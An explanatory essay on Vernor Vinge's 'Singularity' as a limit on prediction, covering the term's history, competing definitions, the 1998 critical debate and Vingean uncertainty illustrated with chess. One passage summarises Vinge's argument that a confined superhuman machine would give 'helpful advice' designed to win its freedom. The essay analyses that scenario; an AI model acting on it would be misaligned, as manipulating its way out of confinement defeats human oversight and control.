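# The Singularity as a Limit on Prediction, and the Criticism of Its Assumptions

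## What does "the Singularity" mean?

In the early 1980s, the American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human. He thought people's models of the future would fail after that event, because minds unlike ours would be shaping history. Other writers have used the word for ever-faster invention, for a runaway process in which machines design better machines, or for the moment when technical growth peaks and starts to slow. These ideas can be true or false separately. For example, a forecaster who expects ever-faster invention can extend a smooth curve of progress into the future, but Vinge thought such extensions would stop working.

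### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved. A simple example is f(x) = 1/x at x = 0. At x = 0.1 the value is 10, at x = 0.001 it is 1,000, and as x shrinks towards zero the value grows past any limit. As x approaches zero from the negative side, the value falls below any limit. At x = 0 the function has no value.

A physical singularity is a place where the mathematics of a physical theory fails. The usual example is the centre of a black hole, a region whose gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, density and the curvature of space-time become infinite at that centre, and physicists take these infinities as a sign that the theory has reached its limit. The singularity is distinct from the event horizon, which is the boundary around the black hole where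 the speed needed to escape equals the speed of light. Nothing that falls through the horizon can return or send a signal out, so an outside observer cannot see what happens within.

Writers on technology often treat the event horizon and the singularity as the same thing. The *FAI FAQ draft*, an introductory text posted on an online forum for criticism, explained Vinge's idea by comparing it to an event horizon beyond which physics loses its predictive power. A commenter objected that physics still works at the horizon and can predict what happens to an object that crosses it; the theory breaks down only at or near the singularity. The science site Science 2.0 makes the same distinction for technology. In an "infinite singularity" some measurable quantity, such as computing speed, becomes infinite, while a "horizon singularity" is a threshold.

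Vinge's claim about prediction needs only the horizon, so it can be true without any quantity becoming infinite. The analogy is with an observer outside a black hole, who may have a sound theory and still get no information from beyond the horizon. The comparison is loose, because an observer can stay outside a black hole forever, while people who live long enough reach the future. Astronomers can also learn something about a black hole from outside, since they can work out its mass from the orbits of nearby stars.

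An older use of the idea gives a different reason why prediction fails. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell's "singular points", where an imperceptible difference decides between two very different results. His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside and a spark that sets a forest alight. Nobody can predict the outcome in these cases because nobody can measure the cause finely enough, not because a theory breaks down or something hides the outcome.

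### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological progress is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician, who had died the year before. Ulam mentions a conversation about how technology and the human way of life were changing ever faster. This trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

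Ulam gives it one sentence. He does not say when the conversation took place or which man chose the word, and he does not mention intelligent machines or the limits of forecasting. Just before that sentence, he quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity's interests might change and its curiosity about science might die out, so the break they discussed may have been partly a change in what people care about. Von Neumann was willing to make forecasts. Ulam found most of his guesses about the events leading to the Second World War "amazingly correct", but adds that he was wrong to expect another calamity almost immediately after the war.

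The British statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture at IBM, that a machine good enough at design could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The better-known version of his argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that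 man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

Good also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought his own theory of the brain would explain part of its behaviour. Ultraintelligent machines would design the later ones, and he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He declined to predict only these engineering principles and continued to guess about the rest.

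Vinge applied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. By his own account, he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and he published a short piece on the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints the central passage, in which history reaches a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge added that science-fiction writers already felt the effect, because anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. Others later called his idea an "event horizon", which suits the argument better than his image of a black hole's centre.

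Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted both von Neumann and Good, but he thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was "the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He repeated the point in a 2001 interview, though he allowed that von Neumann had also expected an unknowable situation. That is a generous reading of the obituary, because Ulam wrote only of human affairs ceasing to continue as people know them, and somebody might foresee such an ending in detail.

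### Competing senses

By the late 1990s the word had spread across mailing lists and its meaning had become vague. Anders Sandberg (1998), who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, complained that everybody seemed to have their own definition. He recalled Vinge's as roughly the point where amplified intelligence of any kind makes development accelerate to extreme levels, a definition about speed that leaves out foresight. The economist Robin Hanson, who organised a discussion of Vinge's idea that year, asked specifically about Vinge's concept to avoid what he called an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Another participant rejected this restriction in a message headed *Singularity*, arguing that Vinge had noticed the Singularity rather than invented it, and that the proper subject was "Earth's Singularity", whatever that turned out to be.

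Vinge shared Hanson's irritation. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) observed that discussions of his work usually turned to quite different things, and he reduced his position to two statements. The first is that superhuman intelligence looks like a plausible result of some further years of technical progress. The second is that such intelligence, if it comes to exist, will bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This second statement is a mild unknowability claim, since it does not say the future will be completely unknowable.

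The fullest list of meanings comes from Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, who found nine in the literature.

| Sense | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
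| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge |
| Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation, for example when artificial minds succeed humanity |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings growing rewards and growing instability, until a crisis changes how the system works |
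| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and begins to slow |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time |

Sandberg classifies Vinge's singularity as a prediction horizon, though he notes that Vinge's 1993 essay mixes several meanings. Infinite progress is the only meaning that behaves like 1/x near zero, and Sandberg doubts that many people believe in it. Because of the word "singularity", some readers nonetheless assume that everyone means infinite progress, and dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible. Writers also differ on whether one machine or a small group would pull ahead or the whole economy would change, and on whether this would happen in a moment or over a long period.

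Sandberg has also divided the meanings into three: a transcension, in which humanity or its successors pass into a posthuman state; an inflexion point; and a prediction horizon. In the overview, he instead groups the nine meanings into accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon. He credits that grouping to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

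In that essay, Yudkowsky (2007) described three "schools", each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claim of Accelerating Change is that people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lives, but technology feeds on itself and speeds up. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies, including artificial intelligence, fairly precisely. The core claim of the Event Horizon school, which Vinge advocated, is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and once technology improves on them, the future will differ in kind from anything people have imagined.

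The Event Horizon's strong unknowability claim goes much further, holding that the future after superhuman minds is absolutely unpredictable and that people can know nothing useful about the world after the Singularity. The argument is that a person would have to play chess at the level of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move, and would likewise have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.

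Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the third school, the Intelligence Explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that increases intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. On this view, the process produces superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best human minds, before it reaches physical limits.

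Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to forecast 2099. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, which rules out any forecast past that point. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because progress would run much faster than the old trend once the new minds took over the work. The strong Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims also conflict with each other, because the claim that self-improvement will lead rapidly to superintelligence is itself a prediction about what happens after smarter-than-human machines arrive.

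A person can accept one sense of "the Singularity" without accepting another. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of accelerating change, has given 2045 as the date of the Singularity, and making such predictions fits badly with the strong unknowability claim. Sandberg describes a hypothetical case in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate while human intelligence stays the same. The machines still overtake people, and this may look sudden because observers notice differences near their own level more than differences far below it. Superintelligence would then have arrived without accelerating change or an intelligence explosion.

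Yudkowsky was more critical of the inflexion point. He objected that it only defines the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest. It has no premises and nothing follows from it, so nobody can argue for or against it as they can with the other three.

Amnon Eden led a group that studied the debate for several years. Despite the confusion, Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, finds three features in every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century. The first is superintelligence, meaning minds so capable that IQ scores no longer measure anything useful about them. The second is acceleration, a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as economic output or the amount of computing that a dollar buys. The third is discontinuity, a turning point in human history that may last from a few hours to some decades. *Against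 the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, also uses a three-part definition, taken from an earlier volume by Eden and colleagues.

This scheme helps specify what a critic denies. In Eden's account, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects minds beyond ours, but rejects the discontinuity because he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier increases in complexity on a cosmic scale. Eden also warns that the term covers two very different scenarios. In one, machines become superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, people merge with their technology and become superintelligent themselves.

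The claim that all careful accounts share the three features is harder to accept. Vinge's two statements of 1998 require technical progress to continue, but not to speed up. Discontinuity also covers both a break in the course of events and a break in people's ability to foresee them, and either can happen without the other. When engineers demolish a dam on schedule, the valley below changes in minutes and nobody is surprised. A share price can drift by small steps to a level that no one expected. Vinge's claim is about foresight, so evidence of smooth progress in AI does not refute it, and evidence of a sudden jump does not establish it.

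### How people use the word now

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the black-hole vocabulary back into the news in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). A takeoff is the transition to superintelligence. Being past the event horizon in Vinge's sense should rule out forecasting, but the essay makes many forecasts. Altman expected systems that reach novel insights in 2026 and thought that robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. In the 2030s, he wrote, people would still love their families and swim in lakes, while intelligence and energy became "wildly abundant". He said only of the discoveries of 2035 that they were hard even to imagine.

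Altman's horizon makes more sense as a point of no return, which is the other property of a black hole's boundary. He described AI's help with AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. That is Good's intelligence explosion, described with a term from Vinge's school. But Altman also denied that there is any break in progress. He wrote that it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve, so his view is also close to accelerating change.

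Others took up the theme in 2026. In January a pseudonymous blogger, prinz (2026), in *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, set Altman's statement beside Mark Zuckerberg's remark that Meta had glimpsed its systems improving themselves and Elon Musk's announcement that we have entered the singularity. He complained that others had copied Altman's ideas mindlessly. In July Altman said that "we are now in the singularity", and again called it part of a single exponential with no decisive tipping point. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of standing in its foothills. Altman uses the word to mean accelerating change. Hassabis's image suggests a gradual climb, and Clark's starting date alone does not show which sense he meant.

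Vinge's sense is still used alongside these. In *What the Singularity Actually Means*, a post online by July 2026, Miessler distinguishes the term from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and from artificial superintelligence. In his account, saying that the singularity is close means that our models of the future are about to stop working, and scores on AI tests provide almost no evidence about that. The point at which prediction fails depends on the observer. The SF Encyclopedia notes the suggestion that earlier versions of our culture could not have predicted our networked present. If so, people have already passed such points without a superhuman mind. Vinge would not have counted these as singularities, because for him the cause had to be a mind greater than ours.

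## Why did Vinge think the future beyond it could not be known?

As a novelist, Vinge found that he could not write a convincing superhuman character. He later turned that difficulty into a general argument about forecasting.

### The novelist's problem

In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee that scientists have raised to human intelligence. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to receive the same treatment, but he once tried something similar and sent it to John W. Campbell, the magazine's editor. Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recounts this in a passage reproduced in *Vinge law*, an online reference page, where he writes that he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss".

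Vinge compared people before the Singularity to a dog, which could never predict television, even with more information. A bright man like Mark Twain could predict it without knowing anything about electronics, because he had the right kind of mind and only needed to reason further from what he knew.

Yudkowsky later turned the lesson into a rule he called Vinge's Law: characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be that smart to know how the character would think. Vinge himself advised writers to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children, in disguise, or in old age after their minds have failed.

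Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's reasoning silly, since his magazine ran stories about space travel decades before NASA existed and about atomic bombs before 1945. The objection is partly right, because an author can describe a superhuman mind by its effects, just as one can describe a rocket by what it does. But a story told from the mind's point of view would need its reasoning, which the author cannot supply. Campbell's rule therefore limits that kind of story, but it does not show that people can foresee nothing of what such a mind would bring about.

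In his 1983 *Omni* column, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", Vinge extended the problem from one character to any realistic picture of an interstellar future. Ten years later, in *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of his best-known essay, Vinge (1993) described "an opaque wall across the future". Writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to keep to plausible science, met the wall first because they wrote specific stories about what technology might do. They had once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to a posthuman age.

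This was a practical problem for Vinge. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in an interview for the magazine *Strange Horizons* (2003) that he liked stories on the scale of galaxies, but that neither he nor his readers were posthuman. One way around the problem was a disaster that set technology back. Another was to limit how intelligent anything could be in different zones of the galaxy, as he did in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Ramshackle Vampire's *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012) recounts how the characters in *Marooned in Realtime* come out of suspended time after the year 2250 and find Earth's cities empty. They suspect that humanity became superintelligent and left, but Vinge never confirms it.

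The experience of these writers is weak evidence about forecasting. A forecaster who only wants to know whether people will survive could answer that without working out the scenes, conversations and particular inventions that a novelist needs.

### The argument of 1993

Vinge first presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He did not number his premises, but his argument runs as follows.

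1. Technical progress will probably produce minds with greater-than-human intelligence.
2. Those minds will then drive progress, much faster than people can.
3. The most important of them will be better than human minds in kind, and not only faster.
4. They will not be tools for human purposes, and they may lack the separate, lasting selves that human ideas about motives and morality take for granted.
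5. People's models of the future assume that human minds make history.
6. Therefore those models will fail, and people on this side of the Singularity cannot know what lies beyond it.

The fifth premise is only implicit in the essay. Vinge came closest to stating it in a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, when he said the situation would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans. He states the essay's conclusion more firmly, describing the Singularity as a point "where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

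To support the first premise, Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up" with it. Large networks might do so together with their users. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. In a later interview with the magazine Lightspeed, he counted at least five routes and expected them to be mixed together. He thought that intelligence amplification, his name for the routes that build on people, was probably easier than artificial intelligence, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

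The premise is safer with several routes, because if one fails, the others remain open. Vinge still allowed that they might all fail. In 1998 he imagined a law under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, though he did not claim that this law was true. A tenfold gain in hardware would then add a fixed amount of effectiveness, and a thousandfold gain would add only three times as much. Progress would stall before any machine reached human level, so existing models of the future would not need to include superhuman minds.

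The second premise comes from a comparison between natural selection and human foresight. In nature, a species tests an adaptation by living or dying with it, so the world "acts as its own simulator". People can simulate a plan in their heads and drop a bad one before trying it, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would bring a similar speed-up. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would then probably arrive in the next century.

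Robin Hanson's 1998 post *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* treated timing as the central dispute. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might build superhuman minds over the next billion years, and that we can hardly picture the world those minds would make. Vinge expected building them to take a few decades, followed by a few years of transformation, and Hanson thought he had not given an analysis to support this. Hanson also pointed out that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress, at least as economists usually measure it.

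Hanson's comparison shows that fast progress would make people face sooner the kind of ignorance that most already accept about the remote future. Speed does not by itself make anything unknowable, so someone can reject Vinge's timetable and still agree with him that superhuman minds would make a world that is hard to foresee.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge introduced the third premise while arguing that nobody could safely lock up a superhuman machine. He asked his readers to imagine being prisoners in their own homes, with masters who think a million times more slowly. A prisoner could do ten years of thinking in about five minutes of the masters' time. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, Vinge argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He called a humanlike mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity" and expected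 it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of thought at that speed.

"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-level mind running faster. Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He plainly thought it would not. In the symposium version of the essay, he added that the result might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind first, so the obstacle is how the mind is organised.

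Only strong superhumanity gives much support to Vinge's conclusion. If a fast human-like mind left a record of its thoughts, people could in principle follow the reasoning, though they might need centuries. Larry Niven, another science-fiction writer, noticed the same difference in his own work. A character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, but a superhumanly intelligent character is still very hard to write. Vinge thought many speculations about superintelligence considered only faster human-like minds and so missed the more important possibility.

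This is also the weakest part of the argument. Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. The dog example shows that some animals differ in kind from people, but not that minds could exist as far above people as people are above dogs. Hanson argued in 1998 that a creature with human-level understanding could understand higher minds at least in general terms, though slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, only reasons for his intuition.

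### Motives and merging selves

Good's hopes for an ultraintelligent machine depended on its being docile, but Vinge thought it would not be. Such a machine would not be humankind's "tool", he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He argued against both confining the machine and building rules into its mind. In his view, rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than machines without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous designs.

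If Vinge is right about this, people lose one easy way of predicting what a machine will do. A tool's owner can usually predict how it will be used, because the owner makes the plans. But people can still understand something they don't control, as a farmer knows that wolves want his sheep.

Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at many different rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. Pieces of a self could then be copied and merged, and self-awareness could grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. He concluded that the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame is based on isolated, unchanging minds that exchange little information.

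The same difficulty affects predictions from motives. We often predict what people will do by assuming that each has one life to protect and expects to be around later to be rewarded or punished. A mind with several copies of itself might care much less about losing one of them. If two rivals merged, there might be no answer to which had won.

Vinge described how this might work in a 1996 essay attached to his 1998 reply to critics. Bacteria of very different types exchange genetic material, so even the losers in their competition often contribute to later solutions. Business corporations can grow, shrink and merge, and a failed company's knowledge often survives it. He imagined a worldwide system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. They would join for a very complex problem, then break up into smaller minds, perhaps of human size, for other tasks. Competition would become a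 kind of sharing in which the losers still took part.

Vinge applied a related argument to individual people. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995), he said that a mind of human capacity could not make good use of a 10,000-year life, which would be like playing a tape loop forever. To live much longer, the mind would have to grow. He compared the original person to a thimble of indigo dye, which would turn the water in a bathtub fairly blue and leave some colour in a swimming pool, but would disappear in the Atlantic Ocean. A person whose mind grew this way could not assume that the later mind would still want what the person wants now.

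Ramshackle Vampire reads Vinge as saying that superhuman intelligence produces motives that humans cannot comprehend. *Marooned in Realtime* gives some support for this. In the novel, a group of slightly superhuman people find a way to distil antimatter from the sun and build a time machine, and only two years later a slightly more intelligent population finds these projects boring. But boredom is a familiar motive, so the episode shows only that outsiders might fail to predict what such people will care about, not that they could not understand it.

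Vinge was also more cautious in the 1993 essay. He thought some notions of ethics would still apply in the posthuman era, and suggested there might be rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. He also recalled Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors. He said most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to explain what the superior gains.

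### Predictions about an unknowable world

Vinge made these and other predictions about a world he also called unknowable. He expected that machines of human-level intelligence would still do humble jobs, and that some of these machines would be very like people but with a dedication that "would put them in a mental hospital in our era". He thought human extinction was possible. He also thought that much of what people value, including knowledge and memory, need never be lost.

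Vinge told Kelly that things would be "completely unknowable" beyond the Singularity. Taken literally, this contradicts his predictions and undermines his own argument. Two of the argument's premises, that strongly superhuman minds will differ from ours in kind and that they will copy and merge themselves, describe the world after the Singularity. If people can know nothing about that world, they cannot know that these premises are true. The argument can support only the weaker conclusion that people may foresee some general features of the later world, and that those features are reasons to expect that they will fail to foresee much of the rest.

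Vinge's defence was that he was offering scenarios, not forecasts. A scenario is a plausible story that helps people decide what signs to watch for and which strategies are safest. In 1998 he admitted that his scenarios did not agree with one another, and called this natural. He jokingly presented the 1996 essay as one "possible flavor of unknowability". This answers the charge that his forecasts conflict. But scenarios help only if people can tell which ones are plausible, which requires knowing something about the world they describe.

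Hanson made the more practical complaint that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" that stopped many intelligent people from thinking seriously beyond a certain point, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it that way. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhuman minds, and that if the transition was slow, doing so would be "a matter of life and death". His answer would make little sense if nothing useful could be known. In 1993 he had also urged people to influence how the Singularity began. He compared this to the way small things can trigger an avalanche, and warned that the right nudge might not be clear.

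### How Vinge narrowed the claim

The most sustained criticism of Vinge came from an exchange that Hanson (1998) organised and introduced in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen of the 34 people Hanson invited commented, and Vinge replied before two weeks of open discussion on a mailing list. Vinge's earlier critics had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, but these critics more often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

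In 1998 Vinge reduced his position to two statements that were much more modest than his 1993 essay. They do not cover how fast the later changes would come or what superhuman minds would want.

Vinge also denied that anything would become infinite. Kelly had introduced the subject in 1995 by describing a singularity as the point where a mathematical function goes infinite, and Vinge had not objected. He now said that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness. He had wanted to convey a "wall" or "prediction horizon", and a place where a simple, smooth model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary". On this account, a better description may exist even if nobody has it yet.

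He still found the mild unknowability claim, that progress would become less understandable, "very credible". He also supported the strong claim, but only by intuition, and he said that a more "level-headed" view of superhuman minds had become more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

Vinge drew on the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a society of many simpler agents. In this picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no more intelligent than a person. It would make decisions using what came up from an enormously complicated society of agents below it. The result would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition, which Vinge found "fairly imaginable". People might understand such a mind's decisions even if they could never check the processing behind them.

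Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he noted that Vinge still liked the word. Vinge continued to use it, telling Blaschke that the world afterwards would be "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity" and that his opinions had not changed substantially since the early 1980s. But his notes for a 2005 talk at the Accelerating Change conference contain the milder wording "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". He seems to have moved between the two versions.

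In a 2008 interview, published in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), Vinge said he was probably "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, and compared humans trying to understand superhuman minds to a goldfish watching an interview. But he conceded that if the transition took years, people might become more intelligent along the way, and it might be "a moot point" that smarter minds are beyond our present understanding. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him as much in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to understand what was happening throughout.

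Moravec's answer depends on how fast the change happens and who gets to take part. Vinge still thought the whole transition could take about a hundred hours, although most of his friends found this very unlikely. In that case, people would have almost no time to improve their own minds, and those with ordinary human intelligence would be unable to understand the future beyond the transition.

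## What exactly would be unpredictable: acts, motives or outcomes?

People could fail to foresee what a superhuman mind will do, what it wants, or how the world will look after it has acted. Vinge's word "unknowable" covers acts, motives and outcomes, but an argument about one of them may not apply to the others. For example, a chess player facing a far stronger opponent cannot predict the opponent's next move, but knows that the opponent wants to win and can be fairly sure that it will.

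### Fast change and failed foresight

In the 1998 exchange, Nick Bostrom distinguished three ideas in "the Singularity". Verticality means that technical change becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence means that minds greater than human ones come to exist. Unpredictability means that people know little about the world afterwards and have no way to find out more. Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three, but he could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If change became extremely fast and superhuman minds arrived, but forecasting still worked, one could say either that there had been no Singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about what it was like. Bostrom called the choice a purely verbal question, worth settling only so that people did not talk past one another.

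A member of a mailing list defined the Singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom (1997) replied in *Re: Black Goo* that such a Singularity depends on the observer. It would not occur for him if he found a meaningful prediction to make about the future of intelligence, even if computing power exploded and change sped up immensely.

In his 1998 reply, Vinge called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. A forecaster who trusted a simple growth model could date even extremely fast change in advance. Sandberg discusses a model in which knowledge X grows at the rate X′ = gX^φ, where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Growth is exponential if φ is 1, but if φ is greater than 1, X becomes infinite within a finite time. With φ = 2, a starting value of 1 and g = 0.05 per year, X(t)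 = 1/(1 − 0.05t), which becomes infinite after 20 years.

Sandberg thinks that factors missing from the model would intervene before X became infinite, and he quotes the view that such a point signals an abrupt change of regime. A forecaster could therefore use the equation to estimate when it would stop working, but not to predict what would come next.

### What counts as a prediction

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 critics, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and asked what that word means. Sunrise is close to certain, but most events that people try to predict are not. In Nielsen's example, the American presidential election between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole, nobody could be sure of the result in advance, but the evidence justified a very high probability for Clinton. Nielsen considered an event predictable to some degree if people do not have to assign equal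 probabilities to its possible results. By this standard, he found it "ridiculous" to claim that people could make no useful predictions about a world dominated by machines (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2019, *Unpredictability of AI*).

Nielsen's definition needs a condition, because anyone can write down unequal probabilities. The probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is not enough by itself either. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a chess position with 20 legal moves. A forecast that gives each move a 5% chance is certain to be well calibrated, but it contains no information about which move to expect.

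Vinge was making predictions in Nielsen's sense, although nobody can yet check them. In the mailing-list posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he wrote that his two statements left the form of the post-human environment "not at all specified or restricted". He then said he thought some scenarios were more likely than others. Hanson, who had wanted a definite theory to criticise, gave up at this point and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

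### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess players use the Elo system, which converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score per game. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The best chess programs are rated roughly 750 points above the best human players. Dividing 750 by 400 gives 1.875, and 10^(−1.875) is about 0.0133, so the stronger side's expected score is 1/1.0133, or about 0.987 per game. Over a hundred games, the weaker side can expect about 1.3 points.

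This number is only an illustration. A rating summarises results against other players in the same pool, and chess programs' ratings come mainly from games against other programs. The difference between a human's rating and a program's therefore has no exact meaning.

The weaker player is much worse at predicting the moves. If this player could guess each of the opponent's moves correctly nine times out of ten, which would be remarkably good, and the guesses were independent, the chance of guessing all 40 moves of a long game would be 0.9^40, or about 1.5%.

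The more convinced people are that a mind is more capable than they are in some field, the less confident they should be about its exact actions and the more confident they should be about where those actions will lead. Arbital calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty", and Yudkowsky had described it in 2008 as "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Anyone who could foresee all of Deep Blue's moves would play chess as well as it does. Its programmers could therefore no longer foresee them all once they had made it better than themselves, but they still knew that it would try to win.

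Arbital uses a thought experiment to distinguish a stronger player's unpredictability from ordinary randomness. Before every turn, a player writes down the probability that Deep Blue will make each legal move. A second machine, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but the player should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

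A surprising move should also change the player's expectations in opposite directions, depending on which machine made it. If RandomBlue makes a move that the player thought unlikely, the lottery has probably landed on a bad move, and the player's chances improve. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so if its choice is surprising, the player has probably missed something and should expect to do worse than before.

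So the player's forecast of the result contains information that the forecasts of single moves do not. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would not need this extra information, because it could follow every line of play to its end. A real player has to rely on the general fact that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead towards a win.

Similar reasoning works outside games. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a friend driving him to the airport. He can predict the destination but none of the turns. To predict the destination, he must believe that the friend wants to take him there, can plan a route and knows the city well enough, but he does not need to know the city himself.

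The uncertainty about moves disappears in very simple games. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and then no opponent can surprise them by playing better than they expected. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* therefore limits the rule about unpredictable moves to fields too complicated for perfect play.

A more serious limit is that people who are confident a mind will succeed can still predict little about the outcome if they do not know its goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had set it, and the rules of chess define a win. Without such knowledge, people can conclude only that the world will end up as the mind prefers, which rules out very little.

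### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the chess argument into a general proof about superintelligence. The claim he sets out to prove is that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions such a system will take, even if they know its final goals. He assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
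2. Suppose that some person can accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person can then make the same decisions.
4. A person who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof rules out predicting all of a superintelligence's decisions, because a person who could do so would be its equal. A person may still predict some of them. For example, a beginner who attacks a grandmaster's queen with a pawn can often guess that the queen will move, without being able to play as well as the grandmaster.

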